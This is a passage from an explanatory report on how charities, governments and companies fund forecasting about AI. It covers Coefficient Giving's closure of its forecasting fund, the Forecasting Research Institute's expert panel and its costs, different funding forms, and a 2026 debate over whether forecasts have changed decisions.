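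| Particular panels, tournaments and questions about AI | $1.9 million | Forecasting Research Institute, $1.2 million |
| Benchmarks, methods and a prize | $0.6 million | FutureSearch, $356,000 |

The forecasting fund gave $15.9 million in 2025, according to one outside tally. If that figure includes the full February award, the institute received 63% of the total.

The fund's last big project was Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* on using AI to improve forecasting and reasoning, with $8 million to $10 million in planned awards, typically $100,000 to $1 million each. The staff wanted projects that were likely to succeed and could affect important decisions, and they favoured applicants who could show that a decision-maker wanted the work. They didn't think a forecast was useful just because its subject was important. If a candidate's chance of winning an election rises from 45%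 to 60%, for example, most people learn nothing about what they should do. The staff also judged that the benefits of better forecasting tools probably outweighed the risk of speeding up AI development.

Applications closed on 7 February 2026. On 25 February, Coefficient Giving announced that it was winding down the forecasting fund. It would still assess the proposals, but expected to support fewer than planned. The fund stopped operating on 30 March. Coefficient Giving still makes "key forecasting grants" through other funds, such as Navigating Transformative AI.

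Neither notice gives a reason. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), published between the two dates, doesn't mention the fund. A shortage of money is an unlikely explanation, because the organisation expected nearly every fund to have a larger budget in 2026. But the letter describes grant-makers' time as scarce and says the organisation has tried to move money to wherever an extra dollar does the most good. Technical AI safety grants rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025, about ten times what the forecasting fund gave. A small fund whose results are hard to measure might seem a worse use of time and money, though this is only a guess.

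### Competing with AI safety research

A forecasting fund compares forecasting projects with one another. If it has $15 million to spend, the tenth-best proposal it receives may get a grant even if the money would do more good elsewhere. Within Navigating Transformative AI, the same proposal has to compete for money with other kinds of projects, such as testing whether safeguards work.

The change should matter least for forecasts about AI risk, because Open Philanthropy was already paying for many of them from its AI budget. That budget provided $532,400 for contests between language models and people (Open Philanthropy, *Metaculus Forecasting Tournaments*) and $100,000 for work on a test of AI forecasters (Open Philanthropy, *Forecasting Research Institute Forecasting Benchmark*). Epoch AI, which studies trends in machine learning partly to help forecast AI's development, received $4,132,488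 from the same budget, according to *Epoch AI — General Support (2025)* on Longterm Wiki, a site that collects grant records.

General platforms have more to lose, because an AI fund has little reason to pay for questions on other subjects. Metaculus, for example, also covers pandemics, wars and elections. Projects on global health, which Tereick's team had hoped to support, no longer have an obvious funder. Some other funding is still available. On 19 March, *Coefficient Giving* (2026), a notice from CSDE, a University of Washington research centre, advertised another of the grant-maker's calls, for courses, fellowships and events. That call still listed forecasting as an eligible subject.

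AI specialists may also be better placed than a forecasting team to use the answers. Someone dividing $157 million among safety projects could ask a panel which dangers will arrive first and act on its forecasts. But that person might also prefer questions that assume the fund's current strategy is right. A separate forecasting team would have had less reason to avoid questioning that strategy.

### An expert panel, from call to forecast

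The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel shows how long a grant can take to produce a forecast. It began with Open Philanthropy's *RFP on studying and forecasting the real-world impacts of systems*, a call for research on what products built from large language models would be able to do within a few years. One suggested project was to ask experts for forecasts, with the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament as an example. Open Philanthropy was particularly interested in conditional forecasts, such as how much harm AI would do if it reached a certain score on a benchmark.

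The call closed in May 2024 after awarding $2 million. More than half appears to have gone to the panel, for which Open Philanthropy recommended $1,071,000 over two years. The grant's description has changed. Open Philanthropy's *Forecasting Research Initiative AI Progress Forecasting Panel*, apparently the earlier version, says experts will forecast "potentially harmful AI capabilities" and developmental benchmarks. The other version lists AI's capabilities, adoption and economic effects, and doesn't mention harm.

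The institute then recruited the experts and wrote the questions. The first survey went out in June 2025, and the first results appeared that November, 18 months after the call closed. Murphy and colleagues reported, for example, that the median expert expected generative AI to assist with 18% of US working hours by 2030, up from about 4% in late 2024. They also analysed 1.7 million words of participants' explanations. A funder can learn more from these explanations than from the 18% figure, because they show what would have to happen for the forecast to be wrong.

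The $1,071,000 grant covers only part of the panel's cost. If all the experts, superforecasters and members of the public answer a survey, their fees come to $72,700. At that rate, the grant would pay for fewer than 15 monthly surveys, with nothing left for staff or accuracy prizes. Three years of surveys would cost about $2.6 million in fees alone, although the real figure is lower because some people skip surveys. Murphy and colleagues thank a private donor, Craig Falls, and the institute can also draw on its general support from Open Philanthropy.

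In June 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute published results from the eighth survey. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes the first time the institute had repeated a question from the first survey. Repetition is the main advantage of paying for a panel over several years. A single survey can show that experts disagree about when AI will reach some level of ability. Asking the same people again can show who changed their mind as the evidence came in. Their answers also give the funder a record to consult when deciding whose judgment to trust.

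### Governments and smaller funds

Governments paid for much of the research that these programmes rely on. Most superforecasters, including many who answer the AI panel's surveys, earned that title in a tournament that IARPA, the US intelligence research agency, funded from 2011. Charities can now hire these proven forecasters without paying for the years of testing that identified them.

Charitable donors have also paid for forecasts intended mainly for government officials. ARLIS used its grant of almost $8 million for platforms meant to answer policymakers' questions. One of these, INFER, later became the RAND Forecasting Initiative. This arrangement can make sense if a government department would use forecasts but can't get approval to buy them, though it doesn't show how much the department would have been willing to spend. In the comments on Tereick's announcement, one reader asked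 who read INFER's reports and whether its staff had regular contact with senior officials.

Governments' AI safety bodies have so far been an audience for AI forecasts rather than a source of funding. The Forecasting Research Institute has presented to the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and to the British department responsible for AI, but hearing a presentation costs an agency much less than funding a standing panel of forecasters. An agency that used forecasts to decide which models to test would have a good reason to pay for them, since it could then choose the questions and keep sensitive answers private.

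Smaller charitable funds can fund ideas that are too small or too odd for Coefficient Giving. The Long-Term Future Fund has made more than 820 grants since 2017, averaging about $43,000 each. It is closing, and EA Funds is replacing it with a Transformative AI Fund, which will support forecasting that helps with AI safety or governance. The new fund started with about $1 million, less than the grant for the expert panel, and expects most of its grants to be below $150,000.

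That is enough to build a prototype or run a short tournament, and it could also pay for a small randomised test of market rewards. But a fund of this size can't fund a large panel for years, so the people running a successful pilot would probably have to apply to Coefficient Giving or another large donor.

### Companies that want something else

Firms sometimes fund forecasting contests to help them hire. The hedge fund Bridgewater Associates offered $30,000 in a contest on Metaculus from January to March 2026, with separate tracks for undergraduates and everyone else. It had made several job offers to top forecasters after the previous contest. If one good analyst is worth a few hundred thousand dollars a year to Bridgewater, a single hire pays for the contest even if the firm never uses a forecast. The questions therefore only have to identify good forecasters. A question about AI risk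 in 2040 would be useless for this because the firm wants to hire within months, long before the answer is known.

AI companies mostly contribute credits for running their models, as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI do for Metaculus's contests between bots. The credits cost a company less than their list price and can't be used to pay human forecasters. In return, the company sees how its models compare with its competitors' on questions whose answers can't be in the training data.

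Investors provide far more money than any of these sources, but they fund exchanges, not forecasts about AI. Kalshi alone had raised $1.6 billion by December 2025, about 40 times the value of the seventeen published awards.

### Who chooses the questions and who gets the answers

The legal form of the payment affects what a funder can ask for. A grant supports an organisation's own plans, so the recipient usually chooses the questions and publishes the results, though the funder can attach conditions. Longterm Wiki's *FutureSearch — Forecasting Question Automation* describes a $356,000 grant to automate writing forecasting questions, with the results to be free to the public.

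Open Philanthropy has funded some forecasting through contracts for specific pieces of work. Under one contract, it paid the forecasting company Hypermind $121,124 to collaborate with Metaculus on an AI tournament covering hardware, benchmarks, research trends and economic effects. According to Longterm Wiki's *Hypermind — AI Forecasting Tournament*, Open Philanthropy doesn't usually publish its contracts. Under a much smaller contract, it paid $7,275 to Sage, a group that builds forecasting tools, for questions about AI progress in 2025 (Longterm Wiki's *Sage — AI 2025 Forecasting Questions*, 2026). Writing good questions may be among the cheapest ways to improve a forecast, since even an excellent panel can't make up for a badly worded question.

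A funder can also award a prize after the work is finished. Open Philanthropy gave the Forecasting Research Institute $75,000 in this way for its write-up of the 2022 tournament. The funder can see what it is paying for and bears no risk that the project will fail. But somebody else has to finance the work first, so such prizes suit organisations that already have money.

| Form | Example | Who chooses the questions | Who gets the results |
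|---|---|---|---|
| Grant | Expert panel, $1,071,000 | The institute, within agreed subjects | Everyone |
| Contract | Hypermind tournament, $121,124 | The buyer sets the themes | The buyer, unless it agrees to publish |
| Prize for finished work | Tournament write-up, $75,000 | The institute, before it knows of the prize | Everyone |
| Recruiting contest | Bridgewater, $30,000 | The firm and the platform | The firm learns whom to hire |
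| Model credits | Metaculus bot contests | Metaculus | Everyone, including the companies that gave the credits |
| Equity | Kalshi, $1.6 billion | The exchange, guided by what people will trade | Prices are public, and shareholders own the business |

A contract is usually the best choice for a regulator who must make a decision next spring, because the regulator can specify the question and the deadline. Someone who wants to know how far to trust AI experts in general would do better with a long grant, since nobody knows in advance which questions will be informative.

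### The 2026 dispute over results

Soon after the forecasting fund closed, a successful trader who had once ranked first on Manifold argued on the Effective Altruism Forum that charities should stop funding forecasting. The trader estimated that donors in the effective altruism movement had spent nearly $100 million on it. Work on other causes had lifted families out of poverty, freed hens from cages or led to laws on AI, but the trader knew of no important decision that a forecast had clearly improved. In the trader's view, supporters had started with a tool they liked and then looked for problems it could solve, as blockchain enthusiasts had.

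The trader accepted that the early grants might have been reasonable gambles, but thought a funder that takes risks has to stop funding the projects that fail. The trader also thought that if forecasts were valuable, donors would mostly be paying forecasting teams or subsidising markets on important questions. Instead, they had paid for platforms and tools, which investors were willing to finance anyway. The trader believed forecasting survived because it was part of the movement's culture and felt productive, although it was mainly a game.

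The chief executive of the Forecasting Research Institute replied, acknowledging an obvious interest in the matter. The reply gave several examples of influence:

- The institute had informed AI companies' policies on what safeguards they need as their models become more capable.
- It had advised senior US national security officials, some of whom became interested after its ForecastBench project suggested that AI would soon match the best human forecasters.
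- Its 2022 tournament had helped to inspire an Open Philanthropy call for better AI benchmarks, because the forecasters expected most existing ones to become too easy within a few years.
- The *International AI Safety Report* and several major newspapers had cited its research.

Most of the details were confidential, so the institute had shown them mainly to its funders. The chief executive also objected to comparing forecasting with malaria nets. A fairer comparison, the chief executive argued, would be with organisations such as Our World in Data, which publishes statistics, or policy think tanks, whose benefits are also spread widely and hard to measure. The institute was only a little over three years old, and most targeted efforts in the field to make forecasts useful to decision-makers had begun in the last few years.

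### Weighing the evidence

The published grants total $38.9 million, so they don't confirm the trader's figure of $100 million, which also included other donors and investments in companies such as Manifold. The grants give more support to the complaint about where the money went. Just over half went to platforms and software, and 5% went to particular AI panels, tournaments or questions. This division is rough, because general support for the institute also paid for forecasts, and forecasting on Metaculus depends on maintaining the platform.

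The lack of paying customers is weaker evidence against forecasting, because organisations underpay for information that benefits everybody, even when it is worth much more than it costs.

Of the cases where forecasts may have changed decisions, the benchmark call is the easiest for outsiders to check. The institute says that Open Philanthropy cited the tournament in the call. This is an odd kind of success, because the funder paid for research that then helped persuade it to pay for more research. If this was the call for benchmarks of AI agents, some of the money went back to the institute, since that call also funded the institute's $100,000 forecasting benchmark.

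Coefficient Giving's letter is a second public example. Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, writes that he had long half-expected AI progress to slow down, but that continued rapid progress now looks like the default. One of his reasons is the institute's finding that new models reached benchmarks much faster than most superforecasters or specialists had predicted. The tournament was useful to him because it kept a record of forecasts that turned out to be wrong. A funder could reasonably pay for such a record, but that is different from paying for accurate forecasts.

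The institute's chief executive admitted disappointment at these errors. They also bear on the claim about AI companies' safety policies, because influencing those policies is only a benefit if the advice is good. One reader of the reply argued that the superforecasters' very low estimates of extinction risk could have made the policies worse. Outsiders can't check this because the work is private. In the chief executive's published example, on AI and biological weapons, superforecasters and specialists broadly agreed, but both groups could be too optimistic.

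Funders have seen some of the confidential evidence, though it shouldn't persuade the public of much. Open Philanthropy had supported the institute for two years before awarding it $10 million in February 2025. A year later, Open Philanthropy decided to close the fund that had made the award. The funder, which was the best-informed judge, therefore seems to have thought the institute worth supporting but a separate forecasting programme not worth keeping. Both decisions are consistent with the chief executive's view that most of the institute's work should compete with other AI projects for money. Another reader pointed out that this sets a higher standard, because the alternatives include research that might directly prevent an accident.

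The standard may be achievable. The panel's $1,071,000 is 0.34% of what Coefficient Giving would spend on technical AI safety over two years at its 2025 rate. If the forecasts made that spending 0.34% more effective, they would cover their cost even if no one else used them. Neither side of the dispute had measured whether the forecasts had this effect.

Eli Lifland, a forecaster who works on AI, had raised the same doubts in 2024. He commented on Tereick's announcement that Metaculus and INFER seemed to have achieved little for their cost, at least in public, and that he expected most forecasting grants to do less good than AI safety grants. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, replied to another sceptic that forecasts of when powerful AI will arrive had probably redirected more charitable money than any other research in recent years.

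Both may be right. Much of the work Habryka had in mind is long reports in which one or two researchers build a model and defend it, whereas panels and platforms collect many short judgments. The institute's chief executive now thinks the two approaches work best together, and wants detailed reports from experts who disagree. If arguments persuade decision-makers more than probabilities do, a funder should probably spend less on collecting more forecasts and more on explaining the ones it has.

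A proper test of whether forecasts change decisions would record what decision-makers intend to do, show the forecasts to a randomly chosen half of them, and then compare what the two groups do. An economist from the Social Science Prediction Platform was working on a randomised trial but knew of no completed ones. The economist also expected that most organisations interested in forecasts would never do anything substantial with them.

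### Depending on one funder

The Forecasting Research Institute has received at least $18 million in published awards from Open Philanthropy, including a small planning grant from before it opened. An organisation that relies so heavily on one donor has reason to avoid annoying it. Nuño Sempere, the programmer who once ran a subsidised trading bot on Polymarket, is unusually frank about this pressure in his newsletter post *AI 2040, forecasting founders, capital allocation, the end of OpenPhilanthropy's forecasting programme* (2026). He writes that he feels "a bit more free to speak" about Open Philanthropy's forecasting grants now that the funder won't renew a grant related to the newsletter.

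The record doesn't support the worry that forecasters will exaggerate AI risk to please a funder that spends heavily on reducing it. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament thought extinction from AI very unlikely, and Open Philanthropy still gave the institute a prize for the write-up. Most of the new panel's forecasts also fall far short of what the leaders of AI companies predict.

A funder is more likely to influence which questions forecasters answer and who gets to answer them. Discussions with Ezra Karger and others helped to shape the call that led to the panel, according to the call itself. Karger already worked with the institute that then won the largest known award, and he became the corresponding author of the panel's first paper. There is no sign of anything improper, and a funder that wants good advice on expert forecasting has few people to ask. But a competitor with a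 different method might have struggled to win a contest partly designed around the institute's approach. Some forecasters have complained more generally that Coefficient Giving prefers established groups to new ones.

Long grants help a little, because with three years of general support the institute can publish an unwelcome result without losing next month's salaries. A second large funder would help more, especially one that cares about different questions, such as a finance ministry interested in tax revenue and jobs or an insurer interested in accidents.

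### AI companies and forecasts about themselves

Companies have a more direct conflict of interest when they pay for estimates of their own models' dangers. They can get a favourable answer even from honest forecasters by choosing which estimates to publish. Suppose a company privately commissions three panels to estimate the chance that its new model will help criminals carry out a major cyberattack. Because their methods differ, each panel is equally likely to report 2%, 6% or 10%, for an average of 6%. If the company publishes only the lowest of the three estimates, the published figure will average 3.3%, and 70% of the time it will be 2%.

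The institute's work with AI companies is hard to assess because the public doesn't know what the companies asked or which answers they ignored. A company can avoid suspicion by announcing each study before it begins and promising to publish the answer. Some details would still have to stay secret, such as which safeguards the forecasters thought attackers could get around, but an outside body could keep the full version and confirm that the public summary matches it.

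Credits create a milder version of the problem. Metaculus writes the questions for its bot contests and scores every entrant by the same rule, so a company can't easily buy a better result. But if several companies withdrew their credits, fewer people could afford to enter, so Metaculus may hesitate to run a contest that would embarrass all the companies.

AI money may soon reach forecasters less visibly, through donations from employees of AI companies. *Closing the LTFF*, a post on the end of the Long-Term Future Fund, mentions billions of dollars that these employees could give to charity. EA Funds cites an estimate that AI wealth could add $37 billion to $100 billion a year to planned giving. These donations would make forecasters less dependent on Good Ventures. But many of the new donors would own shares in the companies whose accidents, profits and regulation are being forecast. A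 sudden fall in those shares could also cut off funding just when an AI accident had made the forecasts most useful.
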